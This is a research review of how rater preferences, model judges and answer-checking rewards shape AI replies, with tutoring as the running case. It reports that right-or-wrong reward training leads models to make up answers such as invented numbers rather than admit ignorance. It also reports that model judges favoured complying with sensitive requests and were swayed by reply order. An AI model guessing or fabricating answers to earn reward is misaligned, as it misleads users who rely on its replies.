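NVIDIA's older datasets score several qualities separately. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 American contractors scored 37,120 replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* repeated this with stronger models and at least three raters per reply. The table gives each measure's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

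| Measure | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Reply length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In the first dataset, the four scores together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (0.8525 squared), so the other three added only 0.3 percentage points.

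The figure of 0.08 comes from pooling replies to different requests, so it is weak evidence that raters hardly cared about length. An essay is longer than a one-line translation, regardless of the quality of either. Raters could still favour the longer of two replies to the same request, so a study of hints has to control for length.

Correctness is harder to interpret, because the 2023 team defined it as including all pertinent facts without errors. An omission therefore lowers the score just as a mistake does, and *HelpSteer2* also has the clause about the task being completely done. The guiding question contains no error but leaves out the roots, so it would score badly alongside "x = −2 or x = −3". We could see a correlation of 0.94 whether raters cared only about truth or cared a great deal about getting a finished result. The same person also gave both scores, so a good overall impression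 could have raised both.

### Which features win comparisons

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, didn't choose the qualities in advance. They let an algorithm find the ways in which paired replies differ across seven datasets:

1. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one reply's numbers from the other's.
2. A small network, called a sparse autoencoder, learned to describe these differences with 32 features per dataset, using about four for any one pair.
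3. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words. The researchers kept a description only if another model could use it to recognise the feature in new pairs.
4. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

The fourth step deals with length, so its results are the most useful for our question. Direct, on-topic replies won almost everywhere. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, concrete and practical answers had a win rate 36 points higher. But the competing replies turned the request into an ethical or philosophical critique, and a hint about factoring isn't evasive in that way.

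The features that involve questions are closer to the guided reply. In the table, a positive number means replies with the feature won more often.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | Gives advice directly instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" | +4 | 8% |
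| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving information | +3 | 9% |
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a website) | Answers at once, without clarifying questions | −3 | 25% |
| LMArena | Asks for clarification or adds caveats before answering | −4 | 11% |
| PRISM (conversations on contested topics) | Asks a follow-up question | −5 | 27% |
| Reddit (comments and their votes) | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
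| Reddit | Asks the user no follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| Tülu 3's preference data | Asks for clarification when information is missing | +4 | 11% |

These numbers don't show a general dislike of questions. In LMArena, answering immediately and asking a question first both have small negative effects. Probably neither effect is real, because only seven of the dataset's 22 features reliably predicted votes, and ten had larger effects than these two. On Reddit, concise, direct advice did very well, but comments without a follow-up question did worse.

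Movva and colleagues report that raters in HH-RLHF consistently disliked uncertainty and clarifying questions. Their figures support the claim about uncertainty, since replies that deflected or expressed doubt lost 14 points. The results for clarifying questions were mixed. Replies that avoided a generic "tell me more" gained 4 points, while those with specific details, including targeted questions, gained 6. Anthropic's crowdworkers seem to have distinguished useful questions from lazy ones, as Anthropic had asked them to do in its instructions about the cat and the dog. The method also worked worst on this dataset, where its features captured only 30% of the signal that a full reward model found, compared with 67% on average.

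None of the 160 features the researchers describe involves giving a hint or leaving a step for the user. The closest is in Tülu 3's data, where replies that didn't give the single-word label the user had asked for lost 11 points, though they also broke the requested format. In Community Alignment, replies that recommended gradual preparation gained 13 points. One told a beginner to draw circles and squares before moving on to spheres and cylinders. This is good teaching, but it also fully answers someone who asks how to start sketching. Replies that put education and learning first lost 6 points, although a reply can do that by recommending a course, without teaching anything.

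Hints may be missing because few pairs contain one, and with 32 features per dataset, a rare kind of reply is unlikely to get its own feature. They may also be missing because the team removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, which would have excluded the quadratic. The team did this because correctness could dominate those labels and the numerical representations probably don't capture it. The researchers also stress that the effects are correlations, so raters may prefer replies with a certain feature because of something else that tends to come with it.

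### Why raters disagree

If only a minority of raters prefer a hint, their reasons matter, because a developer who treats them as careless will discard their labels. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets that had been published only with merged ratings. Raters disagreed substantially about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2.

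Three of the researchers read 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors that some raters may have missed or taken less seriously contributed to 14% and 24%. In 20% and 22%, the request was underspecified and each reply answered a different reasonable reading of it. Differences in complexity contributed to 10% in both datasets. In one pair, the user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and the replies assumed different amounts of physics knowledge.

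The researchers have no category for how much work a reply leaves to the user. They would probably classify a disagreement between raters over the quadratic as underspecification rather than error.

NVIDIA's cleaning removed much of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.39 between raters' preferences in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the helpfulness scores in the published version is 0.79. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the published data leaves out about half of all annotations. The strength of a preference can also depend on who manages the raters. In NVIDIA's 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues noticed that one vendor's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, while another's more often called a reply only slightly better. They suspect that the raters were trained differently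 or that one group had easier requests.

A reward model trained on such data doesn't learn which preferences are contested. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models predicted reward gaps about as large for pairs that divided raters as for pairs on which they agreed. When they used the size of the gap to identify the divided pairs, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where random guessing would score 0.5. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help.

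Their alternative gives each reply a range of rewards, with an average and a spread. Suppose the complete answer's reward averages 1 point more than the guided reply's, and a rater calls the pair a tie if the difference is under half a point. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one rater in 1,000 prefers the guided reply. If the standard deviation is 2, 23% do. The average difference is the same in both cases, so only the spread shows that a sizeable group wants the guided reply. Reward models of this kind predicted raters' choices about as well as the standard ones and scored 0.58 to 0.65 at finding divided pairs. This is a modest improvement, and the developer still has to decide what to do with such a pair.

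Model judges usually pick a winner even when human raters disagree. In MultiPref, the judge picked one in 73.8% of the pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. When one reply complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the complying reply won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both replies refused, the judge favoured those that suggested a solution over those that only stated an inability to help. These requests came from a dataset about harmful behaviour, not from students, but the pattern fits the ranking that most rater guidelines imply, in which a hint is better than a bare refusal.

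Clarifying questions fared worse with model judges than in the human data. On a set of underspecified requests, the judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. In a benchmark of real user requests, the researchers found six divisive, underspecified cases in which one model asked a question, and that model lost five of them. Six cases are too few to prove much. For the quadratic, a reply that covered both readings would give both the roots and a hint.

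### Telling the judge who is asking

Underspecified requests are common in the tests that developers use to compare models. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 requests from five such tests. A language model classified 76% of them as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information, and some requests fell into several categories. The researchers kept 1,881 requests that three models agreed needed more context, and had models write follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", an answer might be that the user has hypertension. Other questions covered the user's expertise, age or purpose, such as whether someone was learning a programming tool for work or as a hobby.

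Judges then compared replies from three pairs of models, with or without this context. In one condition, the replies stayed the same and only the judges learned about the user. In another, the models also received the context before replying.

When only the judges had it, agreement among human raters rose from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71% and from 71% to 74% for the three model pairs, though none of these gains was statistically significant. Agreement here is the share of judgements that match the majority, so it is high even by chance. Three people choosing between two replies by coin toss would score 75%, because at least two of them always agree. These raters could also call a tie, which lowers the chance level, but they still may not have agreed much more than they would have by chance. The researchers had paired models with neighbouring ranks, which made the choice hard. Agreement was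 79% to 82% on the examples where one reply met more of the user's stated needs than the other.

Context had a bigger effect on model judges. Agreement among the five judges rose from 64–73% to 75–81%, compared with the 69% expected if they chose at random. Without context, the judges preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. Given context about the user and the same replies, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. They also reversed their preference in the other two pairs, one of which had been nearly tied.

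When only the human raters had the context, the model that most of them preferred never changed. When the models had it too, the majority preference switched in two of the three model pairs. With 100 examples per pair, smaller shifts could have gone unnoticed, but the result makes sense because knowing that the user is a student can't help a rater much if neither reply was written for a student.

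Raters who knew the context also cited style, tone or length less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and content more often. But Malaviya and colleagues count correctness and completeness together as content, so the change doesn't show which of the two became more important.

General measures of a reply's quality may not predict whom it suits. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), the better reply is the one that fits a described person, and this choice correlated little with any of the five HelpSteer2 scores. But in the easier comparisons, often between a general reply and a personalised one, the verbosity score alone predicted the winner well, so length is a confounder here as well.

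### When the sender may be a student

The quadratic might not count as underspecified in Malaviya and colleagues' scheme, which has a category for requests that need a specific answer and leave little room for interpretation. Their example is a question about the capital of France. The equation has only one correct pair of roots, but the sender hasn't said whether they want to learn how to find them.

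A rater without that information has to guess. Suppose that 70% of raters would choose the hint for a student with a test tomorrow, that 3% would choose it for an engineer, and that one rater in four pictures the student while the rest picture the engineer. Raters then choose the hint in 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.03, or about 20%, of comparisons. This produces the 80/20 split from the earlier example even though most raters agree about each user. If the request said who was asking, the complete answer's Bradley–Terry score would be 3.48 higher than the hint's for the engineer and 0.85 lower for the student, instead of 1.39 higher for everyone.

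If a developer tells only the raters, the reward model still sees one equation with conflicting labels and learns the average again.

All these percentages are invented, because none of these studies shows raters a finished solution next to an equally correct guided reply of similar length. The claim that raters prefer the finished solution is therefore an inference. The evidence for it is that direct answers did well in several datasets, model judges gave clarifying questions low scores, and the guidelines include completeness as a scoring criterion. However, human raters sometimes preferred replies that asked a question, and a clarifying question serves a different purpose from a tutor's question.

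The missing comparison would be simple to run. For a range of exercises, raters would choose between a finished answer, such as "x = 2 or x = 3", and a guiding question, such as "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" One group would see only the exercise, a second would also read that the user is checking a builder's bill, and a third that the user has a test tomorrow. With 400 independent comparisons per group, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The first group's choices would show whether raters favour the finished answer by default, and the third group's choices would show whether they still do when they know the user is a student.

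## Rewards for a correct final answer in reasoning training

A rater who compares a solution with a hint can choose the hint. Many assistants now also go through training in which a program, rather than a rater, judges each reply by checking its final answer. Developers use this check, called a verifiable reward, to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply.

The Tülu 3 team named the method in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. It suits mathematics, where many problems have answer keys, and code, which can be tested automatically. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* that developers increasingly train reasoning models this way. Much of the research from 2026 keeps the method but changes which replies earn the reward.

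### Eight replies to one equation

A common version works in four steps:

1. The assistant writes several replies to the same problem.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each reply, usually from a box that the instructions require.
3. The program gives 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.
4. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes replies above the average more likely and replies below it less likely.

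Suppose the assistant writes eight replies to "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0". Six give the correct roots, one gives the wrong roots, and one asks the student a question. The average score is 6/8, or 0.75.

| Reply | Number of replies | Score | Score minus average | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x = 2 or x = 3" | 6 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| "x = −2 or x = −3" | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

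The last column divides by the group's standard deviation (0.433), as the popular algorithm GRPO does. Other algorithms train a second model to predict the score and compare each reply's score with that prediction.

The question scores 0 because it contains no final answer to extract. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations would have led a contractor to prefer an accurate question to wrong roots, but the program gives both 0. It doesn't penalize explanation, so a reply that explains factoring for a page and ends with both roots earns the same point as the roots alone.

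A hint is penalized most when hints are rare. If an assistant gives hints 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight replies will contain one. When the other seven replies are correct, the average reward is 0.875, so after subtracting it the hint gets −0.875 and each solution gets +0.125. If all eight replies are correct, each reward equals the average and training on that group changes nothing.

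### Guessing when there is no answer

Researchers have mostly studied how this scoring affects "I don't know" answers, not hints. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the assistant believes about the answer. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues also note that this grading gives no credit for asking for clarification.

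The main evidence in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is a survey of ten influential tests of language models. Nine of them give credit for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." The tests measure finished models, and the paper reports no training experiment. But developers want high scores on these tests, and training with verifiable rewards scores answers the same way.

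Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and gave a refusal on a solvable problem a score of 0, the same as a wrong answer. They then tested the models on questions that can't be answered. One asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, but no longer says where the list starts. A model with the standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

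Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct admitted ignorance on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and on 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or below. But these models seldom admitted ignorance even before the training.

Tong and colleagues' results are more mixed. They score several ways of responding to a problem with a missing fact, and asking for the fact ranks highest. After training on correct answers alone, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 3.3 to 6.2, though it started so low that it had little room to fall.

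A second measure, which counts only plain abstention, didn't fall. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose from 72.6 to 74.1 on one set of problems and from 45.8 to 52.1 on another. Most likely, the model still declined about as often but less often did something more useful, such as asking for the missing number. If so, counting refusals alone would miss part of how this training affects the model's tendency to ask questions.

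### Paying the assistant to ask

The simplest remedy is to include problems whose correct answer is "I don't know". Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and on those gave the point only for declining to answer. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems rose from 1% to 81%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 4%.

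The program checked for the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box. The response "Where does the list start?" would therefore have scored 0 on a problem with no answer, the same as a made-up number. The remedy restores refusals but does not reward clarifying questions.

Tong and colleagues sort replies more finely and pay most for a question. Suppose a student's photo of a worksheet cuts off the last number, leaving "x² − 5x + ? = 0". Their scheme would score five possible replies like this:

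| Reply | What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the last number?" | Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| "If the last number is c, x = (5 ± √(25 − 4c))/2" | Gives an answer that depends on it | 0.6 |
| "There isn't enough information to solve this." | Abstains | 0.3 |
| "Assuming the last number is 6, x = 2 or x = 3" | States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| "x = 2 or x = 3" | Makes up the number without admitting it | −1.0 |

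In one study, about 30% of the training problems had a fact removed or blurred. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on the study's scale, compared with 48.7 for a version that had learned only to say "I don't know". The model learned to abstain early in training, but learned more slowly to ask questions and give conditional answers. The comparison somewhat favours the study's method, because the training reward and the test use the same five categories.

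Other teams have found similar remedies. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also checks whether the model's clarification identifies what is missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models write longer reasoning for problems that have no answer than for problems that do. Rewarding models for efficiently judging whether a task contains enough information improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

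The studies disagree about how much learning to abstain harms a model's other abilities, probably in large part because they trained for abstention to different degrees. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions didn't harm its other abilities. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Shi and colleagues' models mostly lost up to 5 percentage points on solvable problems, and up to 10 on one small set. In Tong and colleagues' shorter runs, raising the share of altered problems from 10% to 50% cut accuracy on grade-school word problems from 92.5% to 82.1%.

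These rewards don't help the student with the intact equation, because they encourage the assistant to notice when it can't determine an answer, and here it can. Kalai and colleagues, for example, propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a mistake and 0 for "I don't know". An assistant that is 99.9% sure of the roots expects 0.999 − 0.001 × 9, or 0.99 points, from stating them. A hint contains no final answer, so it would earn nothing under the same rules. The proposal makes the assistant more honest about uncertainty, but no more likely to leave work for the student.

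### Rubrics

A tutor's question can earn a reward only if the scoring covers more than the final answer. One way to score more is to use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A model judge checks a reply against each criterion, and the reward is the share of available points the reply earns. Developers can use rubrics for essays, advice and other work that has no answer key.

The score depends on the rubric's criteria. A rubric for solving the quadratic might give 5 points for both roots, 3 for showing the factoring and 2 for checking the result, and the guiding question would earn few or none of them. A tutoring rubric might give 5 points for leaving the roots to the student, 3 for pointing to a useful next step and 2 for asking one thing at a time, and the same question would earn all 10.

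In the group of eight, suppose the question scores 1 under the tutoring rubric and the seven replies that state roots score 0. The average is 0.125, so the question gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. Correct and wrong roots now get the same score, as wrong roots and the question did before, so a usable tutoring rubric also needs a criterion for accuracy.

A rubric that allows partial credit doesn't necessarily favour admitting uncertainty. WildBench, the only test in Kalai and colleagues' survey without right-or-wrong grading, has a model score replies from 1 to 10. They point out that its rubric may score "I don't know" below a "fair" reply that contains made-up facts.

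Scoring a single reply doesn't have to count against asking a question, even though the judge sees no later turns, provided the criteria give credit for asking. HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, is an example. Its rubrics, written by physicians, assess completeness among other qualities, but one group of conversations is about seeking context. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, for example, a good reply may need to ask for it, and the rubric can include points for the question.

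HealthBench rewards clarifying questions, while a tutoring rubric has to reward questions that make the learner think. Yao, Zheng and Li, in *Beyond Helpfulness*, found such rubrics in a public sample of TutorBench, a test of AI tutors. The parts about active learning credit guiding questions, hints fitted to the student and support that doesn't give away the solution. A developer could turn such criteria into a training reward, but that wouldn't guarantee that the trained tutor teaches better.

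### Solving and teaching on MathTutorBench

If training for correct answers makes assistants worse tutors, the best solvers might be poor at teaching. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on both solving and teaching. The solving task has 1,319 grade-school word problems. In the main teaching task, the model reads a conversation in which a student has made a mistake and writes the teacher's next turn. A small scoring model compares that turn with a human teacher's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

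| Model | Problems solved | Teaching win rate, short instructions | Teaching win rate, detailed teaching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro (tutor) | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| ScienceTutor (tutor) | 62% | 37% | 48% |
| SocraticLM (tutor) | 73% | 39% | 39% |
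| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (mathematics specialist) | 88% | 6% | 7% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between expertise and teaching. Their strongest evidence comes from SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained further on tutoring. After that training, the model's win rate rose from 6% to 39%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 88% to 73%.

The other rows are less convincing. LearnLM solves the most problems and ties for the highest win rate under short instructions. Across all eight models, the correlation between solving and teaching under those instructions is −0.06. Without Qwen2.5-Math it is 0.33, so whether the relationship looks absent or mildly positive depends on one model.

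Yao and colleagues built their diagnostic on the same benchmark's public leaderboard. They combined the solving measures into one score and the teaching measures into another, and used the gap between them to show whether a model leans towards solving or teaching. Across eight models the two scores had a correlation of 0.421, and several models changed rank noticeably when ranked by teaching instead of solving, so a developer can't infer teaching quality from solving scores. The correlation is positive, whereas a trade-off between solving and teaching across models would make it negative. With only eight models, though, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 0.9.

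Macina and colleagues trained the model that produces the teaching score on preference pairs designed to favour scaffolding. In one set, the preferred reply was a teacher's turn that probed the student's thinking or focused their attention, and the rejected reply was the worked solution. In another, one criterion for a better reply was that it didn't reveal the answer. A model that gives the solution therefore scores low largely because of how the pairs were designed, and Qwen2.5-Math's 6% mainly shows that it writes out solutions.

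The scoring model detects some of what teachers recognise as better teaching. On 482 pairs from separate tutoring sessions, it scored an expert teacher's revision above a novice's original 84% of the time. Reward models trained on general preferences did only slightly better than chance on the same pairs, so general preferences were a poor guide to teaching quality.

But a turn can look like good teaching even when the model often can't solve the problem itself. Llama-3.2-3B's turns beat the human teacher's 64% of the time, yet after a student proposed a wrong answer, the model worked out the right one in only 13% of cases. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI tutors, warns that high scores for teaching quality aren't enough to show that students learn, and that a reward can optimise the wrong thing.

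### From competition problems to a student's worksheet

The experiments above trained models on mathematics problems, with no student in the conversation, and measured how the models responded to problems without an answer. None of them compared how many hints models gave learners before and after training, so it is an inference that rewards for correct answers make assistants less willing to guide students.

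Habits from this training can carry over to other tasks. Shi and colleagues used only mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-7B to refuse, but its refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 1% to 94%. An assistant that learns to finish every competition problem might likewise finish a student's worksheet. It might also associate the habit with the format of the training problems, such as the instruction to put a final answer in a box, and behave differently in conversation.

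Evidence from newer models is mixed. In a 2026 paper on the assistance dilemma, Macina and colleagues tested several models before any training with tutoring rewards. They cut off 500 tutoring conversations partway through and used the MathTutorBench scorer to judge each model's next turn. The models also tutored a simulated student in full conversations about 494 problems, and a judge recorded how often they gave away the solution.

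| Model | Win rate for the next turn | Conversations in which it handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 5% |

The last three are reasoning models, and two of them rarely gave the solution away. Training for correct answers evidently doesn't prevent a model from tutoring well. Qwen3-14B gave the solution away almost every time, but its figure is unreliable because many of its conversations hit a length limit. The models also differ in size, age and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

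Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won most comparisons between its next turn and a human teacher's, but it gave away the solution in nearly every full conversation. Scoring only the next turn misses this, because a single good question earns a high score even if the tutor gives away the solution two turns later.

All these models were acting as tutors. Neither test measures what an assistant does when a student types "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" into an ordinary chat without asking it to act as a tutor.

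## Teachers, general raters and model judges on the same tutoring reply

Macina and colleagues' scoring model, trained on teaching pairs, usually distinguished an expert's teaching from a novice's, while reward models trained on general preferences mostly couldn't. The two kinds of training data differed in both who judged the replies and what the judges were asked. General raters judged which reply was better overall, not which one taught better, so the result doesn't establish that teachers and general raters want different things.

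Suppose a student sends "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" and judges compare a finished solution with a hint. The invented percentages below show how often they would choose the hint if the gap came mostly from the question, and if it came mostly from the judge.

| What matters most | General raters, asked which reply is more helpful | General raters, asked which reply teaches better | Teachers, asked which reply is more helpful | Teachers, asked which reply teaches better |
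|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 20% | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| The judge | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% |

If a study asked general raters about helpfulness and teachers about teaching and found 20% and 80%, the gap could come from the different questions or the different judges. To find out which, a study has to change only the question or only the judges. The cause matters to developers because rewriting rater guidelines costs far less than recruiting thousands of teachers.

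### Google's arena for learning

For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team had 189 educators and pedagogy experts play learners in 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal, an opening message and a description of the student. Each educator talked to two AI models in turn without knowing which they were, for a total of 1,333 match-ups (2,666 conversations). A pool of 206 educators and experts then reviewed the match-ups, with about three people assessing each.

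The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of GPT-4o. One of those versions, ChatGPT-4o, was the one then running in the ChatGPT app.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Educators who had played the learner | "In which conversation were you better able to achieve your learning goal?" | Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied for first |
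| Educators who reviewed the conversations | "Which tutor better helped the student achieve their learning goal?" | Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly first |
| Educators who reviewed the conversations | "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" | Gemini 2.5 Pro first, ChatGPT-4o second |

When asked which model tutored better, reviewers preferred Gemini to ChatGPT-4o in 61.0% of comparisons that weren't ties, to Claude in 71.3%, to o3 in 74.2% and to the older GPT-4o in 81.8%.

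The arena had no general raters, so it can't show whether teachers judge differently from other people, but it does show that educators can disagree about the same conversations. Educators who had just played a learner put ChatGPT-4o level with Gemini, but those who reviewed the conversations didn't. One educator who had talked to ChatGPT-4o wrote that "as a lazy student" they would have loved it, but that as a tutor it was "not good at all".

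The LearnLM team explains the shift by saying that what students find helpful in the moment often differs from sound teaching. That is plausible, but more than the point of view changed. Before giving their preferences, the reviewers filled in a 25-item learning rubric on each match-up, which included scoring whether the tutors inspired active learning, so they probably had active learning in mind when asked which tutor helped more. The wording also changed from "you" to "the student". Any of these changes could have produced the shift, and the arena wasn't designed to separate them.

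Google also had a stake in the result because it had recently built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5. The evaluation team is part of that effort, and Gemini's product team helped to identify the use cases behind the scenarios. As precautions, the evaluation team used educators from outside the company who didn't know which models were taking part, gave every model the same instructions, and had outside specialists advise on the rubric.

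Gemini also seems to have taken part in every match-up. Five models can form ten pairs, but the team reports an average of 6.8 people per pair in each scenario, and 49 × 6.8 × 4 is almost exactly 1,333. This suggests that only four pairs were compared, the same number that include Gemini. If so, nobody compared Claude with o3 directly, and their places in the ranking depend on how each did against Gemini.

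Reviewers faulted the other models for direct solutions and exhaustive replies, which suggests that educators penalize complete answers when they judge tutoring. A mathematics specialist complained that GPT-4o "simply gave the student the answers". However, the comments don't show how often each model gave a solution, and the models differed in many other ways. The team leaves open whether its experts' preferences predict what students learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* finds the same gap across the field, with many evaluations of teaching but much less evidence of learning gains.

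### How often educators agree with one another

If teachers shared a clear view of good tutoring, they would mostly agree when judging the same conversation. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025). They recruited 35 people with teaching experience to judge 210 pairs of conversations about school mathematics problems. In each pair, one tutor was a person with teaching experience and the other was MWPTutor, a system that adds safeguards to GPT-4 to keep it from giving wrong feedback. A language model played the student in both. Five raters judged each pair on four qualities, without knowing that any AI was involved.

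The raters' votes favored the AI tutor on every quality, though its small lead on engagement could be due to chance. The table shows the average scores converted into votes. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Quality | AI tutor's lead, in votes per 100 | Agreement among raters (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
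| Conciseness | 11 | 0.11 |
| Engagement | 5 | 0.22 |
| Empathy | 13 | 0.25 |
| Scaffolding | 11 | 0.17 |

Because the votes divided almost evenly, these kappas mean that two randomly chosen raters agreed between 55% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but their task was probably easier. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' raters saw only the first five turns and had to choose between two tutors that were both trying not to give answers away. Teachers might agree much more often about which is better teaching when one reply gives the answer, "x = 2 or x = 3", and the other asks a guiding question.

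The result for scaffolding is especially odd. The human tutors had labeled the intention behind each of their turns while tutoring, and about 62% of the turns in the sample were kinds of scaffolding. The more of these turns a human tutor's conversation contained, the worse it did on scaffolding against the AI tutor. On a scale from −5 to 5, the AI tutor's average lead was 0.18 with one such turn, 0.41 with two and 1.28 with three. The raters didn't see these turns as scaffolding the way the tutors did, though both groups had teaching experience.

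Pal Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the raters couldn't see the student's original mistaken solution. A hint that responds to a particular mistake can look aimless to someone who hasn't seen the mistake.

The raters also seem to have formed a general impression of each tutor, since one rater's judgments of the four qualities agreed more closely than different raters' judgments of a single quality. This happens with other judges and scales too, and it means that a detailed rubric gives less distinct information about each quality than it appears to. Gemini's arena scores, which ranged only from 82.0% to 84.4% across five principles of teaching, may reflect the same tendency.

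The hiring platform, Prolific, doesn't verify its users' qualifications, so some of the raters may never have taught. The study also had no group of raters without teaching experience, so it can't show whether such people would have voted differently.

### Model judges and people with the same rubric

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues gave the same pairs of conversations and the same definitions to three model judges, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three overwhelmingly preferred the AI tutor on all four qualities. People also preferred the AI tutor overall, but the models' scores for individual pairs had little correlation with people's. The models sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two conversations, and the researchers suspect that models favor text written by models.

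Teaching assistants and a model judge agreed more closely in *ExplainRoute* (2026), an audit of programming tutors that don't give answers. Three teaching assistants for an introductory Java course rated 200 replies on the same five criteria as the judge, and the Spearman rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.57. Agreement among the teaching assistants was only fair.

On average, the assistants scored replies 0.27 points higher than the judge did. One of the five versions of the tutor, "No-State", accounts for 0.22 of those points, because it wrote a fifth of the replies and the assistants gave it 3.92 while the judge gave it 2.82. On the other four versions, the assistants scored replies only about 0.06 points higher than the judge did.

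*AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) compares model judges with human annotators on replies to students who had made a mistake in mathematics. For each reply, a judge answers "yes", "to some extent" or "no" to four questions: does the reply point out that there is a mistake, show where it is, give guidance, and make clear what the student should do next? The table shows how often each judge gave the same label as the human annotators. The last column is a small model that Naeem and colleagues trained on human labels for other dialogues in the same dataset.

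| Criterion | GPT-5 | Prometheus 2 | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 67% | 58% | 86% |
| Shows where the mistake is | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| Gives guidance | 70% | 31% | 63% |
| Makes the next step clear | 58% | 46% | 70% |

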